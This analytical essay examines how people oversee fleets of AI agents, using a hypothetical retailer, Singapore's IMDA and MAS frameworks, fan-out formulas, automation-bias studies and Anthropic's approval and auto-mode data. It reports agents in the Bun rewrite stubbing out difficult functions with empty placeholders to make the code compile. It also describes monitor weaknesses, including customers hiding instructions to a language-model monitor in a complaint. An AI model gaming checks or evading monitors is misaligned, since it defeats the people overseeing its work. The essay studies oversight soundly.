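Its proportions wouldn't suit the retailer. If 30% of the fleet's actions needed approval, 180 would arrive each hour, and the retailer would need three reviewers just to handle them. The retailer has only one supervisor, so it needs a much smaller approval class.

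| Class | Examples at the retailer | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Deleting an account, changing an agent's own permissions | The agents have no tool for it |
| Approval | Refunds above 200 euros, sending customer data to a new recipient | The action waits for the supervisor |
| Sampled review | Ordinary refunds and stock orders | The agent acts unless a filter holds the action, and the supervisor checks a sample |
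| Later audit | Notes on an order, changes of delivery date | The manager reviews totals and a few cases each month |

For prohibited actions, IMDA prefers access controls to instructions, because an agent can ignore an instruction but can't use a tool it doesn't have. In its case study of the data company Terminal 3, the human resources director sets a ceiling for each month's payroll, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The director's decision about the whole payroll therefore limits every payment, although nobody approves the payments individually.

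An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for each approval or refusal. This would make six-second approvals much harder, but if writing the reason takes a minute, the supervisor can handle only half as many requests.

### Which actions to review

Suppose 1% of the 600 hourly actions are faulty, or six an hour, and the supervisor recognises half of the faults she sees. If she reviews 60 actions an hour at random, she sees an average of 0.6 faults an hour and catches 0.3, or about one every three hours.

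If an automated filter checks all 600 actions and flags 30 that contain 80% of the faults, she sees 4.8 faults and catches 2.4. That is eight times as many as without the filter, in half the time. Every hour, 3.6 faults still get through, because the filter misses 1.2 and she misses 2.4 of those it flags. The 80% is an assumption, and a real filter could do much worse.

The supervisor still has half of each hour left. She could spend 20 minutes on 20 compulsory approvals and ten minutes on ten random checks of actions the filter didn't flag. If the actions that need approval are faulty as often as other actions, she will catch only one faulty action every ten hours. But if a fault costs 5,000 euros in this class and 50 euros elsewhere, the 20 approvals still prevent 500 euros of harm an hour, while checking the 30 flagged actions prevents just under 120. This is the best argument for sorting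 by consequence as well as by suspicion, because a filter that selects only probable mistakes would direct her to the cheaper ones.

Random checks are a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 actions, the chance that *n* random reviews all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% only after about 3,000 reviews. At 60 reviews an hour, that takes 50 hours, during which the fleet will make the mistake about 30 times. If the supervisor recognises only half of the faults she sees, she needs about 6,000 reviews to reach the same 5%.

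Sampling therefore suits frequent, cheap mistakes. The retailer must put actions that could cause rare, expensive mistakes into the approval or prohibited class beforehand, which it can do only if somebody has thought of those actions.

### AI monitors

The mixed approach relies heavily on the filter. The simplest filter applies fixed rules, such as rejecting a refund larger than the original payment. These rules are predictable but cover only problems that somebody foresaw. A statistical monitor flags unusual behaviour, such as an agent issuing five times its normal number of refunds, but it may miss a fault that all 50 agents have had since launch, because that fault will look normal. A third type of filter uses a language model to read what an agent is about to do. It can judge whether an email reveals too much, which is hard to write as a rule, but it can make mistakes, and a customer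 could hide instructions to it in a complaint.

The monitor's timing also matters, because it can hold an action for the supervisor only if it runs beforehand. If it runs afterwards, it can only show her what to repair. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a paper in July 2026 that proposes checking agents' actions beforehand in finance. As Baker McKenzie (2026) explain, it would put a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution, so that no action goes ahead until the system has declared, authorised and assessed it. The system would check every action but send only some to a person. The paper is not regulatory guidance, though companies have already applied the framework to routine payments within predefined mandates, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026).

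Making a filter more sensitive doesn't always help, because the supervisor has time to review only 30 actions in her half-hour. The filter now flags 30 actions each hour, of which about 25 are false alarms, and she catches about 2.4 faults. If it flagged 120 actions containing 95% of the faults, she would catch only about 0.7, unless the filter also ranked the actions so that she could start with the worst.

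Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, would give monitors an even larger role. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), he argues that no serious technology leader regards a weekly review or a sampled audit as real oversight of such fast systems. He wants one AI system to watch another while people set the rules and remain responsible for the consequences. Critics compare this to letting the police govern themselves. Kazim replies that the monitor must be independent of the system it watches, and that its actions must be logged, open to inspection and reversible. His company sells tools for such oversight, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he is right that random checks catch very few faults. They are still useful for testing whether the monitor works.

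### Escalation and stopping

IMDA recommends matching each type of alert to a response. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a more serious one may halt the agent until a person has reviewed it, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting the system down and switching to a fallback. At the retailer, an oddly worded note might wait until Friday. A refund to a bank account that doesn't match the order would pause the agent responsible. If three agents attempted such refunds within ten minutes, the system would stop all payments and employees would handle urgent refunds themselves.

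This fallback works only if employees still know how to settle a complaint. IMDA warns that people can lose basic skills as agents take over their work, and recommends enough training and practice to preserve those skills.

The framework also recommends denying an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable or the organisation has no approval policy for that kind of action. An agent that finds a way to pay customers in gift cards would therefore have to wait until somebody decides which class gift cards belong to. Waiting can also do harm, for example if a customer needs a refund to pay her rent, so the retailer should name a second approver.

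### Harmless steps that add up

Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that no single action causes. A dishonest customer could split a false claim for 900 euros into five claims of 180, each below the limit for approval. The retailer can fix this by applying the limit to each customer's monthly total.

Other combinations are harder to foresee. Suppose one agent notes that the retailer has 40 heaters in stock when it has 400. The retailer puts the note in the lowest class because anyone can correct it. A second agent relies on the note and places a routine order for 360 more, and a third books a warehouse to store them. IMDA gives a similar example, in which an invented inventory figure leads to excessive orders. The first action seemed minor only because the retailer judged it without considering which agents would use the figure.

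One remedy is to treat data as having a wide reach if other agents rely on it, so that a large change in recorded stock goes to a stricter class. Monitors can also look for unusual sequences of actions, and testers can run the agents together. But the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several agents interact, as IMDA acknowledges, so nobody can list every dangerous combination. The manager therefore needs to watch totals such as stock, refunds and complaints, which may reveal the harm even if each action behind it looked normal.

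### Filters that share the agents' mistakes

A filter is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agents. Suppose the retailer extends its returns period from 14 days to 30 but leaves the old policy in a shared folder. The agents wrongly refuse customers who return goods after 20 days, and a filter that uses the same folder does not flag the refusals.

Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's case studies, had a related problem with a system that fills in security questionnaires. The company used a language model to judge whether each answer matched the evidence the agent had retrieved. Early in development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents. Such a judge will presumably approve an answer that matches an expired document. The company solved the problem by organising its documents so that the system used only current ones.

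If shared mistakes reduced the share of faults that the filter flags from 80% to 20%, the supervisor would catch 0.6 faults an hour instead of 2.4. That is still twice as many as she would catch with 60 random checks, so a mediocre filter is better than none. The greater danger is that the retailer would still believe the filter was flagging 80% of faults.

Her ten random checks an hour can correct that belief. In a 40-hour week she checks 400 actions that the filter passed. Over ten weeks, she will find about four faults if the filter works as assumed, but about 17 if it catches only 20% of faults. Planting known faults would test the filter faster, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

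The retailer can also make shared mistakes less likely by giving the filter different information. For example, a rule in the payment system that reads the original order doesn't depend on an agent's summary of it. Buying the monitor from another company may help less than it seems, because both products could run on the same model.

### Who may change the limits

The classes protect customers only as long as the retailer keeps risky actions in the strict ones, and it has a financial reason not to, because every approval costs money. Under IMDA's framework, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, which data they can reach and how problems escalate, while product teams build and monitor the agents. Users may also set their own limits. The framework suggests a full governance review before an organisation changes how much autonomy its agents have, but a lighter one for small changes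 to their instructions. That distinction is risky for a fleet, because adding "only with proof of damage" to the instructions of 50 agents could lead to thousands of refusals.

Several organizations in the case studies have relaxed their controls or expect to. As safeguards improve, Dayos will reconsider whether its agent can take some of the riskiest actions. Stability Solutions has employees vet messages before they reach its public agent, and expects this to become unnecessary as the agent improves. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lets programmers run coding agents in isolated environments with fewer approvals. GovTech's change seems reasonable because the isolation replaces some of the approvals. Whether Stability's plan is reasonable depends on how the company decides that the agent has improved enough.

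A quiet period is weak evidence that a higher approval limit is safe. Suppose the retailer raises its limit from 200 euros to 500 before Christmas, which frees ten actions an hour from review. Over six 40-hour weeks, 2,400 such actions go ahead. If one in 10,000 would cause a disaster, there is a 79% chance that none of them does, and the manager may well keep the higher limit and consider raising it again.

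The supervisor's record can also mislead her manager. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything automatically. But a manager who wants to save money can use the same low rate to argue that the approvals are unnecessary. The retailer would have to plant faults in the actions she reviews to learn whether she is careless or the agents rarely make mistakes.

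A sensible rule would let the supervisor stop an agent or tighten a limit immediately, but require more people and more evidence to loosen a limit. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the fleet's output should approve the loosening, and the retailer should record what would make it reverse the decision.

A regulator could set a minimum by listing actions that must always stay in the approval class. Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, has not done this. In guidelines issued in October 2026, it expects banks and insurers to match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk. The expectations take effect in two stages, in 2027 and 2028. Each institution can decide how to meet them, and MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

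CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports that the government is also considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, including independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work. A week after that announcement, IMDA introduced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). If the retailer had to show an accredited tester why it raised its limit to 500 euros, six weeks without incident would probably not be enough evidence.

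## How many agents one person can oversee

Supporters of individual approval want the retailer to hire enough reviewers, while supporters of system-level duties doubt that it could afford enough of them to keep up with a large fleet. Robotics researchers have studied a version of this problem since the early 2000s, because armies and rescue teams wanted one operator to control several machines.

### The fan-out formula

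Dan Olsen and his colleagues at Brigham Young University used the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can control effectively. Their estimate depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person needs to bring it back to that level. Fan-out is then

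FO = NT/IT + 1.

While the first machine works alone for its neglect time (NT), the operator can attend to NT/IT others, where IT is the interaction time each machine needs. Counting the first machine, the operator can oversee NT/IT + 1 machines in total.

Each of the retailer's agents works for four minutes before it proposes an action, and the review takes one minute. One reviewer can therefore handle 4/1 + 1 = 5 agents, and 50 agents need ten reviewers who never pause. If reviewers spend 80% of their time reviewing, the retailer needs 12.5, rounded up to 13. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the retailer would need 15 reviewers.

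If the retailer requires approval for only 30 of the 600 hourly actions, the average agent needs the supervisor once every 100 minutes, so NT is 99 minutes and fan-out is 100. Fan-out rises even though the agents haven't improved, because the retailer has changed which actions need a person. The formula doesn't measure whether that change was wise. People who disagree about how many agents one person can oversee may actually disagree about which actions need a person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) accordingly treats the oversight of a fleet as a problem of allocating scarce attention.

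The share of work that needs review also depends on more than the agents' accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. Presumably the second system was better at flagging doubtful cases. At those rates, the retailer would need four reviewers for the first system and three for the second, before allowing for breaks.

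### Queues and unnoticed problems

The basic formula assumes that the operator responds as soon as a machine needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a machine spends waiting, *WT*:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Some of this waiting comes from queues. Suppose a reviewer oversees five agents, each of which works for four minutes on average before it needs her, and each review takes a minute on average. If the agents took turns perfectly, she would review 60 actions an hour. If the timing is random, several agents will sometimes need her at once while at other times none will, and standard queueing theory predicts that she will review only about 48. She will be idle for about a fifth of the hour, and actions will wait about 1.2 minutes for her on average. Including that waiting time in the formula reduces fan-out from 5 to about 2.8.

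For an approval gate, 2.8 is probably too pessimistic, because an agent waiting for approval is late but does no harm. The retailer could also shorten the wait by having all its reviewers share one queue, though each would then know less about any particular agent. Waiting is more dangerous with drones and with agents that act without approval, because they keep going in the meantime.

To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. Queues caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, while problems the operator hadn't noticed caused 264 seconds. Including all the waiting lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could handle by 36% to 67%.

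The most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, still showed a 36% drop. An on-the-loop supervisor works in much the same way. The operators who struggled most had software that highlighted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones in trouble. The retailer's supervisor could likewise become absorbed in a screen full of interesting alerts and miss agents in trouble.

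Three people per version is a very small sample, and Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction. Later work suggests that even such limits tend to be too high. Perkins (2025) argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that the older models are too optimistic, partly because their variables don't separate what a robot can do from how its operator behaves.

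### Do people catch errors when they have time?

Hiring 13 reviewers helps only if people with a full minute usually find the fault, and psychologists have had reason to doubt that they do since the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simplified flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right, but the researchers had told them that the gauges were always reliable. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students with only the gauges did so 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

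Professionals also miss errors. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, mentions flight-simulator studies in which pilots missed an error about 55% of the time even though they had the information to catch it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and rated on a standard scale how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then made the wrong rating more than half the time. A real system would probably make fewer mistakes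 than one in four, and its users might trust it even more.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on the kind of work that the AI Act classes as high-risk. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the software, which a longer review wouldn't give them.

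These experiments tested people who received bad advice, which isn't the usual case. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the pair tended to do better than either, and where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Pairs did worse than the better of the two mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as an approval does.

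This supports part of Ben Green's case against oversight rules, but the average hides differences between cases that matter to the retailer. If the agents handle ordinary refunds better than the supervisor does, her changes will probably make those decisions worse, though she might still be better at the few cases that depend on a message in the customer's file. Most of the experiments also measured average accuracy, which is weak evidence of how well a person stops a rare disaster. They came out before mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about people who supervise agents.

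### What users of a coding agent approve

Most evidence about agents comes from programming. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public interface are for software engineering.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users shift from approving actions to watching the agent as they gain experience. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to do some monitoring. However, the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users should have interrupted or whether they did so in time.

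Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, but the same users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate can simply mean that nearly all the actions are safe, and some of the rejected plans must have been safe but not what the user wanted. Even so, people appear to think harder about a single plan than about each command in a long series.

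Anthropic then paid for a study of whether users would notice a dangerous command. In the study, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more other requests.

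The company ran the same commands through its "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action so that a person doesn't have to approve it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. If testers judged independently and each had the same 13.6% chance of noticing, about 15 people would have to review each command to do as well.

Using the testers as a second check would have helped very little. The classifier stopped 937 commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, so the two together would have stopped 943. Apparently the commands that got past the classifier were also hard for people to recognise.

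Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the comparison may favour the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a dangerous command ran. A programmer whose customer database was at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the same study, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

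A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from another model.

Even a catch rate of 13.6% can justify requiring approval for the actions that could do the most damage. In the earlier example of an agent that asks to delete a live database, one request in 200 was a mistake that would cost 500,000 euros. An approver who catches 13.6% of those mistakes saves an average of 340 euros per request, and one who catches 5% saves 125. Both far exceed the 50 cents that a minute of her time costs. The study is therefore a strong argument against asking for approval of everything, which seems to be what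 reduces the catch rate to 5%, but a much weaker one against asking rarely. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what happens to human review when AI multiplies the work. It studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it.

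The company reached its goal. The average developer produced 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI use alone multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The company had also hired more people, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

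The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% in early 2025 to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People kept reviewing carefully. The number of pull requests with comments rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month both before and after. But silent approvals nearly tripled, and pull requests that nobody reviewed increased ninefold. This is roughly what the fan-out formula would predict if each person has a fairly fixed capacity for careful review.

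These figures measure only visible effort, since a reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without comment, or may leave a trivial comment. Reviewers didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were as likely as the others to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

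Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share of reverts, in which a team undoes an earlier change, fell slightly. The revert rate can't establish that the company lost nothing when people reviewed less. For a revert to happen, somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Fewer people are in a position to notice faults if fewer read the code.

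A flat revert rate has several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or AI may have written safer code. Human review may never have caught many serious faults, in which case the company gave up little. The faults may also still be in the code, undetected. The number of reverts per developer increased by about 1.4 times, more slowly than output. He and his colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and warn that their measures miss incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. To find out whether review worked, the company would have to plant faults and count how many its reviewers found before and after the change.

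Review also seems limited in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though people may have read some of these without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI and found that 79% of those merged had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

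*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations and separates out contributors it classes as fleet operators. Other people formally reviewed about 50% of these operators' pull requests in early 2024, when there was no detectable use of AI. That share later fell below 30%, or to a median of 40% among projects that stayed active throughout, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on which projects are counted.

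### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner supervised more agents than the retailer's supervisor does, apparently with good results. He used them to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate it. He did it in 11 days with around 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, which ran up to 64 agents at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

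The result contained about a million new lines. At a brisk 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them all, more than a working year. Sumner read many of the lines, but he spent most of his time on the process that produced them.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with the model, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Whenever one agent wrote code, at least two others had to look for reasons the code was wrong, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows and read their output. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions for all the agents instead of correcting the code by hand.

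This let him deal with faults that would have been hopeless to fix one at a time. Two minutes into the full run, agents started disrupting each other's unfinished work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked the agents to make the program compile, and they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject long excuses for workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He was on the loop in the expert group's sense, since he both monitored the operation and kept redesigning it.

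Bun's tests made this possible. They predated the translation, didn't depend on the programming language, and contained over a million checks. When the agents first ran the full set on the company's test servers, 972 test files failed. Sumner merged the new version only after every test passed on all six types of computer, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. He didn't immediately release it to ordinary users.

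The tests and the reviewing agents still missed 19 known regressions, by Sumner's count. These are features that used to work and broke in the new version, and he says his team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust's compiler removes that kind of line from the released version of a program, so the feature worked in testing and failed for users. The reviewing agents may have missed it because they ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the code.

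Nineteen is a small number for a million lines of code, but it includes only the problems people had found by July. A team of human engineers would also have broken things, but there is no figure for comparison.

The case shows that one person can direct 64 agents in favourable conditions. Sumner knew exactly what the finished program should do and could check it automatically. Until he merged the code, he could discard any mistake with little loss. In the formula's terms, his agents had a very long neglect time because the tests, rather than Sumner, kept their work at an acceptable level.

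The retailer has none of these advantages. No test can determine whether an agent was right to believe a customer who says her parcel never came, and a refusal affects her at once. The retailer's fleet is smaller than Sumner's but harder to oversee, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how well one person can oversee them. To come closest to his arrangement, the retailer could let agents draft decisions, test them against old complaints, and release them in batches.

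### Does oversight erode the skill it needs?

Sumner could recognise an empty placeholder or a bad workaround because he had spent years writing Bun himself. According to the World Economic Forum article, future overseers won't have such experience. People keep their judgement through practice, and agents are taking over the work that provides it. On this view, a better agent can weaken oversight, since the overseer gets less practice and the remaining errors become harder to see.

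Much of the article's evidence is a comparison of AI's rising benchmark scores with human experts' scores, which shows that AI has improved but not that people have got worse. Its example of a lawyer who loses her feel for contracts after two years of reviewing AI's drafts is plausible but hypothetical.

Some direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before they began using it, and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, but a fall of about a fifth in so short a time is worrying.

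Newcomers may not acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure long-term effects. Some participants who asked the AI for explanations also did well, which suggests that the loss depends on how people use AI.

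The claim is partly right, but weaker oversight doesn't always lead to worse results. Suppose the retailer's agents get 2% of actions wrong and the supervisor catches half of those mistakes, so 1% of actions harm customers. Later the agents get only 0.5% wrong, but she has lost so much skill that she catches only a fifth of the mistakes. Customers are still better off, because only 0.4% of actions harm them. Her lost skill matters more for the rare, serious mistakes that the better agents still make, and when the fleet is down and she has to settle complaints herself.

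The results for the most experienced radiologists showed that skill alone isn't enough either, so an employer that trains its overseers well should still test whether they catch errors.

Singapore's framework and the World Economic Forum article both recommend regular practice to preserve skills. If the retailer's supervisor spent two hours a week settling complaints without the agents, at five minutes each, she would settle 24 and use only a twentieth of her working time. Replacing her is harder. She learned to judge complaints when the retailer still employed people to settle them, and if agents now do all of that work, her successor will have had nowhere to learn it.

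## Whether duties to manage risk change what firms do

A supervisor can't properly review every action of a large fleet, but system-level duties are a good replacement for that review only if they change what organisations do. Supporters expect that a retailer required to analyse its risks will find and fix problems, while sceptics expect it to file a long document and carry on as before. There is hardly any direct evidence about fleets of agents, but factories, meat plants and mines have had similar duties for decades.

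Even there, the evidence is thin. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), which examined how several countries regulate pipelines and offshore drilling, reports that claims about the merits of different types of rule are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking.

### Factories that had to plan

The best study of such duties, Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), concerns toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. She looked at how many pounds of toxic chemicals each plant released, how many chemicals it reported, and what it did to prevent pollution.

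The plants with planning duties cut their releases by 30% more than the others, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which funded the research. These plants were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The analysis allowed for differences between plants and firms, for other regulations, and for how much each state's residents cared about the environment. The study wasn't randomised, so another difference between the states may explain part of the result.

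The result is impressive because at least one of the states, Massachusetts, didn't require plants to follow their plans. Planning can help without such a duty if it reveals changes that save the plant money. Stavins and Miller expect plants that can reduce pollution cheaply to do so once they have planned, and plants with high costs to do little more than before. Similarly, a hazard analysis might show the retailer that its agents pay some refunds twice, which the retailer would fix without the threat of a fine.

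The plants reported their own releases, and they had to report a chemical only if their use of it reached a threshold. Stavins and Miller describe an imaginary plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of one, and its use of the other falls just below the threshold. Its reported releases drop from 1,000 pounds to 495, but its actual releases could still be 995. This effect may account for up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. Similar thresholds applied in states without planning laws, so the problem doesn't invalidate Bennear's comparison, but it could exaggerate the laws' benefit if they gave plants an extra reason to stay below the threshold.

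Better monitoring can distort the figures too. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Suppose a plant releases 1,000 pounds and reports only 800. If an inspector starts checking, the plant might cut its releases to 900 and report them accurately. Its reported pollution would then rise even though it was polluting less.

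### Meat plants and mines

The evidence is less clear for the 1996 rule that made US meat plants analyse their hazards. Before the rule, about 20% of the chicken carcasses that the Department of Agriculture tested carried salmonella. The share fell below 12% by 2002, then rose above 16% in 2005. The rule applied to the whole industry, so there was no comparison group like Bennear's. It also introduced limits on salmonella, so the improvement may have come from the limits rather than the planning.

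The department also lost a penalty in 2001, when a federal appeals court ruled that it couldn't close a Texas processor, Supreme Beef, merely because the company's ground beef had failed the salmonella tests. The whole industry, including chicken producers, learned from the case that the department had less power to act on a bad result, which may have contributed to the later rise.

The Australian researchers Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair reached a more pessimistic view from fieldwork on mine safety. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* describes a company whose mines all had the same safety systems and standards but interpreted and applied them differently. Trust between workers and managers helped to explain why some of its mines had better safety records. In another case study, a company that had let each mine run its own safety arrangements struggled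 to adopt a more centralised approach. Planning duties imposed from outside failed to change behaviour at its mines.

Mistrust can also stop a safety system from getting the information it needs. In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, Gunningham and Sinclair cite an investigation into the 2006 collapse at the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania, which found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting before the accident. In *Building trust*, they report a later study of ten sites belonging to three coal companies. Their book *Managing Mining Hazards* concludes that audits, reporting and monitoring are fully effective only when trust and commitment support them.

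These case studies show how a safety system can fail, but not how often it does. They are also compatible with Bennear's result, because the average still improves if planning leads a third of plants to cut their releases sharply and the rest ignore their plans. But it matters a great deal to customers which kind of company they are dealing with.

### Compliance on paper

Many firms set up systems for obeying the law in general, with checklists, named staff and internal reviews. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash reviewed the research on these systems in *Compliance Management Systems* (2021). Firms with certain types of system break fewer rules and manage risk better, but the effects seem modest. A large organisation generally also needs suitable attitudes among its managers, a supportive culture and good information technology.

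Outsiders have trouble telling a system that works from one that exists only for show. US prosecutors and courts consider a firm's compliance programme when deciding on charges and sentences. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, observes that effectiveness is hard to measure and that even a firm's own managers struggle to tell what they gain from spending on compliance. A firm can easily count the employees who have finished a training course, but a court can't tell from that figure whether they behave any differently.

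After the US banned discrimination at work, employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because an employer could have them whether or not it treated people fairly. She and her colleagues later examined about 1,000 federal court opinions and found that judges had increasingly taken such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. An employer could therefore gain some legal protection from a procedure that didn't help its staff.

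### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tested a system-level duty for hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

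For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University checked whether 391 employers had posted audits and notices to applicants. They searched in the autumn of 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

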